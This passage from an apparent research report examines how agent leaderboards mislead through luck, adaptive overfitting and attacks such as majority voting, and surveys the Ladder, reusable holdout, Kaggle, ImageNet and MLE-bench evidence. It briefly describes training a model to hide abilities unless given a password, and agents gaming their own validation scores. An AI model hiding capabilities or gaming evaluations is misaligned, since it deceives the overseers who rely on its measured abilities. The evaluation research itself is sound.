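Suppose a contest has 100 tasks and two finalists, A and B. Agent A always solves 40 of the tasks, solves another 40 half the time, and never solves the remaining 20. Agent B has the same success rate as A on all but 20 tasks. It always solves 10 that A never solves, and never solves 10 that A always solves. All attempts are independent.

| Measure | Tasks solved, on average |
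|---|---|
| Either agent, in one run | 60 |
| Agent A, in all of five runs | 41 |
| Agent A, at least once in two runs | 70 |
| A or B, with one run each | 80 |
| A or B, with unlimited runs | 90 |

The leaderboard would show a winning score of about 60. A customer who needed the same task done correctly every time could rely on agent A for about 41. An attacker who could tell right answers from wrong ones could get 80 by running both agents once, and close to 90 by running them repeatedly. For that attacker, the model's ceiling would be at least 30 points above the winning score, with no improvement to either scaffold.

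Running B as well as A raises the total from 60 to 80 tasks, but running A twice would have raised it to 70, so only ten of the extra 20 tasks come from B's different abilities. In a real contest with one run per agent, an organiser could not separate the effect of B's abilities from the effect of a second run. Liu and Han could do so only because they repeated their runs.

The combined figure is useful only if someone can pick out the right answer. ARC-AGI makes this easier by accepting two answers for each puzzle, so a combined system can submit one from each solver. People also gain from combining their answers. Two people who tried the private tasks of the original ARC-AGI scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every task.

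A similar example involves NVARC's winning entry. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a puzzle solver that uses no neural network and costs a small fraction of a cent per task. The solver scored only 13.3% on ARC-AGI-2's public tasks, but combined with NVARC's entry it scored 31.5% on the Kaggle leaderboard. NVARC's own 24% came from an earlier contest and probably a different test set, so the gain is uncertain. If most of it is real, a very cheap addition could have improved on the best of 15,154 entries.

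### Testing with a known ceiling

Nobody knows the most a commercial model can do, so it is hard to measure how far a competition's best score falls below that limit. An experimenter can avoid this problem by hiding an ability on purpose. Suppose a model solves 70% of a set of tasks, and the experimenter trains it to solve only 20% unless the prompt contains a password. Teams that do not know the password then try to raise the score. If the best team reaches 60%, it has recovered 40 of the 50 hidden percentage points.

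The result would depend on the teams' access to the model. A team that can train the model further may be able to undo the experimenter's training, while a team that can only write prompts has to find a way around it. To learn how well a particular contest elicits ability, the experimenter would need to give the teams the same access, time and budget as that contest's entrants.

A good result would be only partly reassuring. It would show that the teams could recover an ability the model already had in working order, but an ordinary model may fall short for other reasons, such as lacking the right tool or a good way to divide up the work. The 70% figure could also be too low, because it is only what the experimenter managed to get with the password.

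A bad result would be easier to interpret. If capable teams could not recover an ability that the experimenter knew a model had, their failure to find a dangerous ability in another model would be weak evidence that the other model lacked it.

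## Why can repeated scoring on the same tasks produce false progress?

The winner's luck and adaptive overfitting to earlier scores can both make a contest's best score too high, even if no agent cheats and no answers have leaked. Statisticians have worked out how large each effect can get.

### The luckiest of many entrants

Suppose 50 teams enter agents that are all equally good. Each would solve 80% of all tasks of a certain kind, and the organisers score each agent on 89 of them, the number in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays from the true rate by chance, is

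**√(0.8 × 0.2 / 89) ≈ 0.042, or 4.2 points**

If the 50 scores are independent, the highest will on average be about 2.25 standard errors, or 9.5 points, too high. The leaderboard would show a winner at almost 90%, but that agent would solve about 80% of new tasks. With 1,000 equally good entrants, the winner's score would be about 14 points too high.

In practice the scores are not independent, because all the agents face the same tasks. If the tasks are easy, every score rises, which gives no agent an advantage. Suppose every agent always solves the same 60% of tasks and solves the rest half the time. The average is still 80%, but luck now matters only on the remaining 40%, and the winner's expected excess falls to 7.5 points. The scores of similar agents may vary even less. When Liu and Han repeated runs on the hardest software repairs, about 13% of outcomes changed. At that rate, the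 luckiest of 50 copies of one agent would gain about 6 points on 89 tasks. The excess also shrinks if one agent is much better than the others, since it can win without luck.

The same thing happens within a single team that tries 50 prompts and reports the best result. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call this the winner's curse and propose a correction. The team stops searching and freezes a shortlist of candidates. It then splits a separate pool of test questions many times, each time using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score the weighted choice. It reports the average score across all the splits. In tests with eleven open-weight models, the correction sometimes changed the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt was better than the default.

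### A guarantee for systems fixed in advance

A contest organiser may want to know how wrong the scores could be without assuming anything about the agents. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives an answer for a system that its developers finished before seeing any scores. On n randomly chosen tasks, the chance that its score is wrong by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²n). For k such systems, the chance that at least one score is that wrong is at most k times as large. Setting this total equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

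**ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )**

With probability at least 1 − δ, all k scores are within ε of the true rates. For 50 systems and δ = 0.05, the error is at most 21 points on 89 tasks and 2 points on 10,000 tasks. The 21-point bound is more than double the 9.5 points above because it covers any pass rates, and unlucky contests as well as average ones.

The number of systems matters little because it appears only inside the logarithm. A hundred times as many systems would raise the limit on 89 tasks from 21 points to 26. Adding tasks helps much more, but lowering the limit to 5 points for 50 systems would take about 1,500 tasks.

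The guarantee covers a contest in which each team submits once and nobody sees a score beforehand. On a standing leaderboard, the guarantee stops applying as soon as a team changes its agent in response to a score.

### When scores guide the next attempt

Suppose a team has chosen its first agent and will choose its second after seeing the first one's score. On 89 tasks there are 90 possible scores, from 0 to 89 solved, so there are up to 90 possible second agents. For each of those there are up to 90 possible third agents. The team submits only one agent at each step, but which one depends on the test tasks, so a guarantee has to cover every agent the team might have submitted.

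*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, uses this count to limit the damage. After k submissions on n tasks there are at most (n + 1)^k possible agents. Putting that number into the earlier formula in place of k gives an error of roughly

**√( k ln(n + 1) / (2n) )**

The number of submissions is no longer inside the logarithm, so the error can grow with the square root of that number. For 50 submissions on 10,000 tasks, the limit on the error rises from 2 points to 15. On 89 tasks, the limit exceeds 100 points, so there is no guarantee.

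Actual errors might be much smaller than this upper limit. To show that errors can be this large, *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that lets a competitor climb a leaderboard without learning anything about the problem.

### The majority-vote attack

One example is a test with 1,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers are hidden and, as far as anyone can tell, random. An attacker submits 250 sets of random guesses and gets a score for each. About half the sets score slightly above 50% and half slightly below. The attacker reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, so that a set with 49% correct becomes one with 51% correct, then answers each question by majority vote of the 250 sets.

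After the reversals, each set is right on about 51.3% of the questions. On a given question, right votes outnumber wrong ones by 6.3 on average, while chance typically moves the difference by about 15.8 (the square root of 250) in either direction. The right answer therefore wins the vote on about 65% of the questions, and the leaderboard shows that score even though the vote does no better than chance on new questions.

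In general, each set's advantage is proportional to 1/√n, and voting multiplies it by about √k. When there are far fewer submissions than questions, the final score is approximately

**1/2 + (1/π) √(k/n)**

Voting does far more damage than picking the luckiest guess, as the expected scores on 1,000 questions show:

| Submissions | Luckiest single set | Majority vote | Majority vote on new questions |
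|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 53.6% | 57.1% | 50% |
| 250 | 54.5% | 65.5% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 78.8% | 50% |

Blum and Hardt's original attack throws away the guesses that score badly. The version that reverses them comes from the code in *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017). The paper also proves that the error grows at least in proportion to √(k/n). This lower bound matches the upper limit except for the logarithm, so the textbook's counting argument was not too pessimistic about the worst case.

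Rounding the scores is a weak defence, because the attack still works if the published scores are accurate only to within 1/√n, which is about 3 percentage points for 1,000 questions. Limiting submissions helps, but it also makes it harder for honest teams to improve their agents.

### The reusable holdout

Another defence is to reveal less information with each answer. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents a procedure for repeatedly checking models built on a training set against the same held-out set. The procedure has a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, and a limit on how many times it will reveal information about the held-out set.

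1. Calculate the model's score on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. If the two differ by less than the threshold, report the training score. The threshold includes some random noise, so nobody can tell exactly where it lies.
3. If they differ by more, report the held-out score with random noise added, and reduce the budget by one.
4. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

In the second step, the developer already knows the training score and learns only that the held-out score is close to it. The third step reveals more, but the noise hides the effect of any single held-out example, so the developer can't work out which examples to exploit. This use of noise comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without exposing the individuals behind them. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) explains that the number of safe uses grows roughly with the square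 of the number of held-out examples.

Dwork and colleagues tested the procedure on made-up data with no pattern to find. The data had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes. A simulated analyst selected 500 attributes that seemed to predict the answer in both sets and combined them into one model. An ordinary held-out set put this model's accuracy above 63%, when its true accuracy was 50%. The reusable holdout gave an estimate within about 4 points of the truth. When the researchers made 20 of the attributes slightly informative, the analyst could still find a good model using the reusable holdout.

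The experiment used a less cautious setting than the proof requires. Taken literally, the theorem requires about 14 million held-out examples to answer 100 questions to within 10 points at 95% confidence, with a budget of ten. Dwork and colleagues did not intend anyone to apply those settings directly, and much smaller sets may work well, but an organiser with a few dozen agent tasks cannot rely on the proof.

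### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt noticed that a leaderboard only needs an accurate score for the best submission so far. Their algorithm, the Ladder, compares each new submission's score with the current record. If the new score is higher by more than a fixed margin, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old record, and the team learns only that it did not clearly improve.

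This greatly reduces the number of ways a contest can unfold. With a margin of 5 points, the record can rise at most 20 times between 0 and 100, no matter how many submissions arrive. A list of when those rises occurred and what the new scores were would describe the whole history. The feedback could therefore have led to far fewer different agents, so the counting argument gives a tighter limit.

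The choice of margin involves a compromise. A small one gives away more information, while a large one makes the leaderboard coarse. With the best choice, the Ladder's error is at most of the order of

**( ln(kn) / n )^(1/3)**

The error again depends on the number of submissions only through its logarithm, but it shrinks with the cube root of the number of tasks. To make the error ten times smaller, an organiser needs roughly 1,000 times as many tasks, compared with 100 times as many when the systems are fixed in advance.

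The table compares the limits on the error, in percentage points, at 95% confidence. The Ladder's limit applies only to the best score so far and uses the margin that makes the limit lowest.

| Situation | 50 submissions, 89 tasks | 50 submissions, 10,000 tasks | 5,000 submissions, 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems fixed in advance | 21 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Systems depend on earlier scores, all scores published | No guarantee | 15 | No guarantee |
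| Systems depend on earlier scores, Ladder | 74 | 15 | 17 |

The Ladder helps a lot when there are thousands of submissions and thousands of tasks. With 89 tasks, its leaderboard might be wrong by 74 points, so its guarantee is hardly better than none.

Blum and Hardt also wrote a version that sets the margin automatically, publishing a new score only if the improvement is larger than one standard error of the difference between the two systems. On 89 tasks, an agent that gained six tasks and lost two would be 4.5 points better, with a standard error of about 3.1, so it would set a new record. An agent that gained five and lost three would not. In a simulation with 4,000 hidden labels, this version withstood the majority-vote attack because each new record made the next one harder to set by luck. But its accuracy has not been proved, and the test is lenient, since an agent no better than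 the record holder would pass it roughly 15% of the time.

### Attacks on the Ladder

Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues found in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (2016) that the Ladder could fail badly on small samples. They simulated 120 cases with 1,000 measurements each and divided the cases about equally among training, leaderboard and final test sets. They then shuffled the outcomes so that no measurement could really predict them.

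The attacker submits 1,000 models, each using a different measurement, and notes which model was the last to set a new best score. The attacker keeps that model's measurement, submits 999 new models that each combine it with one of the others, and repeats the process. After ten rounds and almost 10,000 submissions, the leaderboard showed an error of about 0.4, on a scale where always guessing the average gives 1. The expected error on new cases was still about 1.

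With about 40 leaderboard cases, the Ladder's mathematical guarantee rules out almost nothing, so the attack does not disprove it. The attack also depends on unlimited submissions. Chaibub Neto and colleagues reduced the damage by publishing an average over random resamples of the leaderboard cases instead of the exact score, which made it harder to tell which measurement had helped.

Larger tests are not completely safe either. The majority-vote attack fails against the Ladder because random guesses soon stop setting records. Hardt's 2017 paper describes an attacker who knows the answers to some easy questions. The attacker deliberately gets these wrong at first, then corrects a few at a time, so the score keeps rising and the Ladder keeps publishing new scores. Adding noise to the scores mostly stopped this attack in simulations, and Hardt proved a better error rate for a noisy version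 of the Ladder, proportional to about 1/n^0.4.

The most effective noise was about three times the chance variation in the score from random guessing. That is 1.5 points on a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions, which most contests could tolerate, but 16 points on a test of 89 questions, which is enough to hide most real differences between the leading agents.

### Agent tasks and multiple scores

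Random guessing can be used to overfit a test of yes-or-no questions, but not most agent tasks, because a random answer would almost always fail. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) studies the cases in between and finds that overfitting becomes harder as the number of possible answers grows. An attacker can get around this by taking two working systems and choosing at random which one answers each task. Each task then has two options again, and the attacker can use a vote to combine the choices that scored well.

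Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, tried this on saved results from four language-model benchmarks, each combining five to ten kinds of task. They compared two ways of reporting scores. The first revealed a submission's overall score only if it set a new record. The second revealed the submission's score on each kind of task, unless an earlier submission had scored at least as well on every kind. The attacker made 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others.

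With overall scores only, the attacker came first on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones in 49% of trials, averaged over the benchmarks. With separate scores, this happened in 95% of trials. At the 90th percentile of trials, the gap between reused and held-out scores rose from 4.1 to 8.4 points.

The Ladder protects a leaderboard because there is only one record to beat. When a leaderboard reports many separate scores, a submission that fails on one may set a record on another, so the attacker keeps getting feedback. Allouah and Duchi proved that, in the worst case, the Ladder loses most of its advantage even when the number of separate scores grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. This matters for agent leaderboards that report results by task type, or cost alongside accuracy, because the extra detail is useful to readers but also gives entrants more to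 fit their agents to.

### Worst cases and ordinary teams

These results don't predict how much an ordinary team will overfit. The attacker in the majority-vote example uses every submission to extract information about the hidden answers. A real team usually uses its submissions to test bug fixes or new tools, and many of those changes would help on new tasks too. The limit of 74 points means only that the mathematics can't rule out an error that large, and the actual error may be much smaller.

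The counting argument assumes that a team might react differently to every possible score. If the team uses each score only to decide whether to keep or drop its latest change, it could have built at most 2^50 different agents after 50 submissions. The limit then falls from 15 points to about 4 on 10,000 tasks, but it is still 46 points on 89 tasks. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes a similar idea from Arora and Zhang, who in 2021 proposed estimating overfitting from how much information it takes to describe a model to an expert who knows the field but has seen nothing that could have leaked from the test. If that description is short, the model cannot contain much information from its scores.

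Blum and Hardt suggest that teams may protect themselves without meaning to, because a team that responds only when it has clearly beaten the record is in effect following the Ladder's rule. Allouah and Duchi doubt that this protection carries over to leaderboards with many scores, but leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. The worst case seems to have been rare on older leaderboards with a single score. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* reports little evidence of substantial overfitting across more than a hundred Kaggle competitions.

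## Why did earlier machine-learning competitions show so little overfitting?

Kaggle's contests are the best historical evidence on how much ordinary teams overfit, because every submission gets two scores. Entrants receive the whole test set without the answers and submit predictions for all of it. Kaggle divides the examples into a public and a private part, usually at random, and doesn't reveal which examples are in which. Entrants see only their public scores during the contest, so if they have fitted their systems to the public part, those scores should be higher than their private ones.

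### Public and private scores

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and colleagues compared the two scores in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They looked most closely at the 34 contests that ranked entrants by accuracy, the percentage of correct answers.

They first compared public and private scores across all the submissions to each contest. In 33 of the 34 contests, the two scores rose together and stayed close. They then looked at the 10% of submissions with the highest public scores, where overfitting should be worst. Even there, the two scores usually differed by less than one percentage point. The table gives the results for the four accuracy contests with the most submissions.

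| Contest | Submissions | Public examples | Private examples | Top 10% of submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting outcomes | 35,247 | 249,344 | 249,343 | Scores nearly equal |
| Allstate insurance purchases | 24,532 | 59,657 | 139,199 | Public scores about 1 point too high |
| TensorFlow speech recognition | 24,263 | 3,171 | 155,365 | Private scores slightly higher |
| Cdiscount product images | 5,859 | 530,455 | 1,237,727 | Scores nearly equal |

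Finally, they calculated how often a random division of the test set would produce a gap as large as the one observed. Large gaps were more common than chance would predict, especially among the top 10%, and least common among teams' first submissions. Mild overfitting would produce this pattern. But with hundreds of thousands of examples, even a tiny gap is statistically significant, and the calculation did not account for many submissions probably being near-copies of one another.

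The other 86 contests used different scoring methods and gave similar results. Kaggle had published only total scores for these contests, so the researchers could not estimate the effect of chance.

Kaggle's rules may have discouraged overfitting. Kaggle awards prizes based on the private score, so a team that overfits the public examples is likely to lose. A team on a standing leaderboard with a single public score doesn't have this reason to avoid overfitting.

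### The exceptions

Five of the accuracy contests had unusually large average gaps. In one, where entrants had to identify the surface a robot was moving on, the organisers confirmed that they had drawn the public and private examples differently. Another had about 4,000 test examples, but all were brain recordings from seven people. A third had a public test of only 90 examples, and the last two had private tests of 209 and 100 examples.

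Roelofs and colleagues do not count these as cases of adaptive overfitting, partly because the gaps shrank among the very best submissions. They warn that a very small public test set makes scores noisier and overfitting easier, since entrants can work out which examples it contains. They suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum. But the speech recognition contest had fewer than a third as many public examples and showed no sign of overfitting.

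Agent benchmarks resemble these exceptions more than they resemble the typical Kaggle contest. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, one fewer than the smallest public test. A larger benchmark may resemble the brain-recording contest if its tasks come from a few software projects, because a trick that suits one project could help with all of its tasks. If organisers write the hidden tasks later than the public ones, or have different people write them, the two sets may differ in difficulty, as they may have in the robot contest. In that case, a lower score on the hidden tasks would not prove overfitting.

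### A new test for ImageNet

ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, is closer to a standing leaderboard. For almost ten years, researchers tuned their models and reported their scores on the same 50,000 images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test by repeating the original procedure. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, paid online workers to check the labels, and selected 10,000 images. The models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test.

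Chance could explain only about one point of the fall. To find out whether overfitting explained the rest, Recht and colleagues compared models from different years. Later models had benefited from more years of tuning on the old images, so overfitting should have made their scores fall furthest. But the order of the models hardly changed, and the better models lost slightly less. On average, the relationship was

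**new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points**

A model that scored 75% on the old test would therefore score about 63% on the new one, and a model that scored 80% would score about 68.6%. The five-point improvement on the old test corresponds to a gain of about 5.5 points on new images. An older method that did not use neural networks lost 11.0 points, about as much as the best model's 10.7.

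The new images were probably harder. When Recht and colleagues used only the easiest of the images they had collected, the models got almost exactly their original scores. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced much of the fall in scores to how Recht's team had matched the new images to the original ones. The matching relied on noisy estimates of how often workers agreed that an image fitted its label. Correcting for this noise left 3.6 points of an 11.7-point fall unexplained. Overfitting may explain some of those 3.6 points, but so may other differences between the tests.

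This result is less reassuring for a safety decision than for a researcher choosing between models. The ranking was sound, but the best model's 83% accuracy was more than ten points higher than its accuracy on slightly harder photographs.

### Tuning on the test on purpose

A controlled experiment can separate overfitting from changes in difficulty. For *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five small image and language benchmarks. In each run, they trained a model with 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate. They then selected one combination by its test score and one by its score on separate validation data, and compared the two choices' test scores.

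On the two image benchmarks, the two methods led to the same test score in 41% and 48% of runs, nearly always because they had picked the same combination. On one of the language benchmarks, the scores matched in only 13% of runs. Choosing by test score inflated the results, but usually by less than the scores varied from run to run, and it hardly changed the ranking of the models.

That comparison with ordinary variation is generous, because tuning on the test can only raise a score, while luck can also lower it. Fregonara and colleagues also drew their settings at random instead of choosing each one based on earlier scores. Their experiment therefore measures the gain from picking the luckiest of 30 attempts, and a team that spends months studying its results might gain more. They acknowledge that a model tuned on the test has an unfair advantage over one that isn't.

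### Proposed explanations

The simplest explanation is that the tests were large, since luck matters less when there are more examples. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) shows what can happen with less data. It reanalyses a large collection of tuning runs, excluding those where tuning never produced a real improvement. In about 60% of the remaining runs, overfitting did no harm, but in about 10%, the settings that looked best did worse on new data than the ones the run had started with. In a closer analysis of datasets with 500 to 5,000 examples, overfitting was less common and less severe when there was more data.

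The size of the test set cannot be the only reason. If one attacker had used all 35,247 submissions to the voting contest for the majority-vote attack, the score could have risen by about 12 points on a test set of yes-or-no questions that large. The actual gap was close to zero, so entrants must have been doing something much less harmful.

Competitors may have been submitting very similar models. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected from their accuracies alone. Similar models tend to get lucky on the same images, so picking the highest score overstates accuracy less. By the standard calculation, researchers could test about 257,000 models on ImageNet's 50,000 images and still expect every score to be within one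 percentage point of the model's true accuracy, provided they had chosen all the models in advance. Allowing for similarity raises that number about fourfold.

Mania and colleagues get a much larger figure, about 100 million models, by assuming that some images are easy for every model and that models make independent mistakes on the rest. Real models' mistakes are not independent, but the researchers argue that this probably makes overfitting even harder.

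The number of possible answers to each question also matters. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* shows that, when an attacker starts with no knowledge of the answers, the number of submissions needed to inflate a score by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of possible answers. The paper's strongest attack on ImageNet gained about 3 points from 5,000 submissions, even though it used a good model's predictions to narrow down the answers. The majority-vote attack would gain about 10 points from the same number of submissions on 50,000 yes-or-no questions. But 40 of the Kaggle contests used a scoring method normally meant for yes-or-no questions, and they also showed little overfitting.

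Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, offer an explanation that does not depend on the type of question. They imagine an expert who fell asleep when the test was created, and ask how long a message the expert would need to rebuild a current model. For ImageNet, the message could say "train with momentum 0.9" without explanation, because that technique is older than the test. But it would have to explain batch normalisation, a later technique that may have become popular because it did well on ImageNet.

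The shorter the message, the less the model can have overfitted. Arora and Zhang estimated that two well-known ImageNet models needed messages of about 360 to 1,030 bits, depending on how they counted and whether the expert knew of an influential earlier model. One model was wrong on 4.5% of the test images when allowed five guesses per image. Their method puts its true error rate at no more than 7.4% to 9.5%, at 95% confidence. These limits allow some overfitting, but much less than the worst-case theory does.

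### AI agents that train models

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu) carries out this thought experiment with AI agents in place of the sleeping expert. The agents did machine-learning research, so the scores measure the models they trained, not the agents themselves. Every agent used Claude Opus in Claude Code.

One agent, the explorer, repeatedly changed a training program, trained a model and received the model's score on a validation set that the agent could not see. A second agent read the record of this work and summarised the best strategy in at most 32 tokens. A third, the reproducer, received only the summary and the training data, and tried to build an equally good model. The researchers also held out a set of examples that none of the agents could use.

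They ran the experiment on eight datasets, including images, census records and text, and tested a summary each time the explorer set a new record. The reproducer matched the explorer in 38 of 41 tests. A summary could be as simple as the name of a standard model and a few training settings. Without a summary, the reproducer did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the 32 tokens contained the useful discoveries.

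The definition of a match was fairly loose, since the reproducer's score could be up to 5% worse than the explorer's in relative terms. For an explorer with 94% accuracy, that allows a drop of 4.7 percentage points, more than the overfitting in most Kaggle contests. The held-out examples are stronger evidence, because the explorers' scores on them stayed close to their validation scores throughout.

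In another experiment, the explorer learned only whether each new model had beaten its previous best, a stricter version of the Ladder's rule. On all eight datasets, it did as well as it had with full scores, and sometimes slightly better. It had evidently been using little more from the scores than whether a change had helped. On the five classification datasets, the gap between validation and held-out accuracy never exceeded 1.9 points.

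The researchers then tried to make the agents overfit. They let the explorers read the validation examples and answers, and told them to aim only for the highest possible validation score. For some datasets they also made the validation set much smaller (200 images instead of 5,000 in one case) or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score. Reproducers with 128-token summaries matched none of these 38 inflated results. They also fell short at six of the other 64 checkpoints, so a failure to reproduce a result does not prove overfitting.

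This supports the idea that a short description can contain a good strategy but not the details of thousands of examples. It doesn't show how much an agent would overfit a small test if it saw only its scores, because the explorers always overfitted by training directly on the validation examples. The researchers also changed the instructions, the access and sometimes the size of the validation set together.

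### What carries over to agent leaderboards

Entries in agent competitions are probably similar to one another, as they were in earlier competitions. In Liu and Han's study of software repair, agents that shared a model mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks, even when their scaffolds differed. Teams also build on one another's public scaffolds, and many of their changes, such as better error recovery, should help on new tasks too.

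Short descriptions mostly stop protecting against overfitting when a benchmark has only tens of tasks. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, a 32-token description can hold roughly 530 bits. That is enough to record five yes-or-no facts about each of 89 tasks, but far too little to record even one about each of 5,000 images. Limiting feedback to whether a model set a new record also protects a small benchmark less than a large one. With 50 attempts and up to seven new records, the basic formula in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* guarantees that the final score is within 4.7 points of the truth on 5,000 examples, but only within 35 points on 89 tasks.

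Prompts also make it easier to fit particular tasks. A scaffold's developer can add a sentence to the prompt that helps with a single task, such as a warning about an unusual file format, whereas a researcher cannot use a learning rate to correct one chosen mistake because it affects how the model treats every image. The developer may not realise that the sentence is too specific, since it looks like ordinary good advice. Solving one more task on an 89-task benchmark raises the score by 1.1 points, which is more than the typical gap among Kaggle's top entries.

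Kaggle's entrants never saw the test answers, but many agent benchmarks have public tasks, and some, like Terminal-Bench, include worked solutions. Developers who can read the tasks and study why their agent failed each one are closer to the explorers that could read the validation set, though a careful team can avoid misusing this access. They can also run a public benchmark privately as often as their budget allows, whereas Kaggle recorded every scored submission.

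Agent leaderboards often also give a score for each kind of task, and such scores made Allouah and Duchi's deliberate attack much more effective. On HELM Lite, one of the benchmarks they used, false first places rose from under 1% of trials to 99%. Kaggle's good record with single scores may therefore not apply to more detailed leaderboards.

An organiser could adapt the reproduction experiment to an agent contest by giving a new team a few lines describing the winning scaffold and having them rebuild it without seeing the tasks or any scores. If the rebuilt agent did much worse than the original, the original might have been fitted to the tasks, or the description might have left out something important. If it did equally well, the organiser would still have to check the description for hints about particular tasks, which would be easy with only a few lines to read.

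## Do agents tuned for a leaderboard do worse on new tasks?

Kaggle's entrants rarely overfitted, but agent benchmarks are usually much smaller, and developers can often read all the tasks. To find out whether tuning an agent on such tasks helps elsewhere, a researcher has to run it on tasks its developers have not used. The researcher also needs an untuned version of the agent, because the new tasks may simply be harder. The gain that fails to carry over is then

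**lost gain = (tuned − untuned score on the old tasks) − (tuned − untuned score on the new tasks)**

If tuning raises an agent's score from 50 to 70 on the old tasks but only from 40 to 45 on new ones, 15 of the 20 points gained do not carry over to the new tasks.

Few studies report all four scores. In one that does, the lost gain was about 23 points with one tuning method and close to zero or negative with two others, but the study used only 22 tasks. Other studies make only part of the comparison. None of them measures dangerous capabilities, apart from a few security exercises.

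### What a benchmark should hold out

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) argues that overfitting is a more serious problem for agents than contamination is for models. A model may not remember a test question from its training data, but a developer can write the answer directly into an agent's code. On many agent benchmarks, a table of answers could score 100%.

Holding out some tasks prevents overfitting, but the right tasks to hold out depend on how general the agent is supposed to be. Kapoor and colleagues sorted 33 agent benchmarks into four levels of generality and checked whether each had a suitable held-out set.

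| What the agent should handle | Example | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task under fixed conditions | US grade-school maths problems | More problems of the same kind | 1 of 2 |
| One task under changing conditions | Booking a flight after the website's layout changes | Altered versions of the task | 4 of 10 |
| Any task in one field | Using the web | Whole tasks, such as those on unfamiliar websites | 3 of 18 |
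| Tasks in any field | Web browsing and robotics | Whole fields | 0 of 3 |

Only eight of the 33 benchmarks had a suitable held-out set, even though the researchers counted a stated intention to create one. Seventeen had no held-out set and no sign of a plan for one. The survey dates from 2024, so newer benchmarks may do better. The researchers often had to guess which level a benchmark's creators had in mind.

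Their main example is WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on copies of six websites. The top agent at the time, STeP, solved 35.8% of them, more than ten percentage points ahead of the next best. Its developers had written fixed procedures for particular tasks. To find a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, for example, STeP added "/user/" and the person's name to the web address. This stops working if the site changes its address format. An agent may need dozens of such procedures for one task. If a task needs 30 and each has a 98% chance of still working, the chance that all 30 work is only about 55%.

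This design was reasonable because STeP's developers aimed to solve a known list of tasks. But someone choosing an agent for other websites could easily misread the score. Kapoor and colleagues expected STeP to do drastically worse on unfamiliar sites, where none of its procedures would apply. They did not test this, so the size of the drop in its score is unknown.

### MLE-bench

MLE-bench tests agents on past Kaggle contests. An agent trains many models, compares them on validation data, and submits one model's predictions for a test set whose answers it should not see. The main measure is the medal rate, the share of runs that would have earned at least a bronze medal.

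The model with the best validation score is often not the best on the test. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Toledo and others chose each run's final entry by its test score rather than its validation score. This raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points. Agents could not have achieved all of that gain by choosing their entries better, because choosing by test score also favors models that were lucky on the test.

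This gap normally lowers an agent's MLE-bench result, because the agent overrates one of its models and submits it instead of one that would score higher on the hidden test. The loss is therefore a shortfall in the accounting identity, not inflation.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, tried to close the gap with an agent called AIRA2. Earlier agents had divided up the data and calculated their validation scores themselves. This left room for lucky divisions, faulty scoring code and deliberate gaming. In one case, a bug produced perfect validation scores, which ruined the rest of the search. The researchers took scoring away from the agent and divided the labelled data into three fixed parts:

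1. The agent trains its models on 80% of the data.
2. A separate program scores each model on another 10%. The agent sees the score but not the answers, and uses it to guide the search.
3. The last 10% plays no part in the search. The system uses it only to choose the final entry.

They ran the agent three times on each of 30 contests and measured its percentile among the original human entrants. With the old scoring method, it reached the 57th percentile after 24 hours and was at the 56th after 72 hours. With the new method, it reached the 72nd percentile after 24 hours and the 76th after 72 hours. The medal rate after 72 hours was 61% with the new method and 47.5% with the old one. Choosing the final entry by test score would have added only about four percentile points after 24 hours and slightly less after 72 hours.

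The researchers conclude that the earlier agents suffered from noisy scoring and had not memorised their validation data. Their evidence is that AIRA2 did almost as well when it chose its final entry using the data that had guided its search as when it used the untouched 10%. If it had overfitted the search data, the gap should have been much larger. But picking a model because of a lucky division of the data is also a kind of overfitting, since the apparent gain vanishes on new data. The researchers also warn that agents with more computing power may still overfit a fixed validation set.

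### The dispute over test scores

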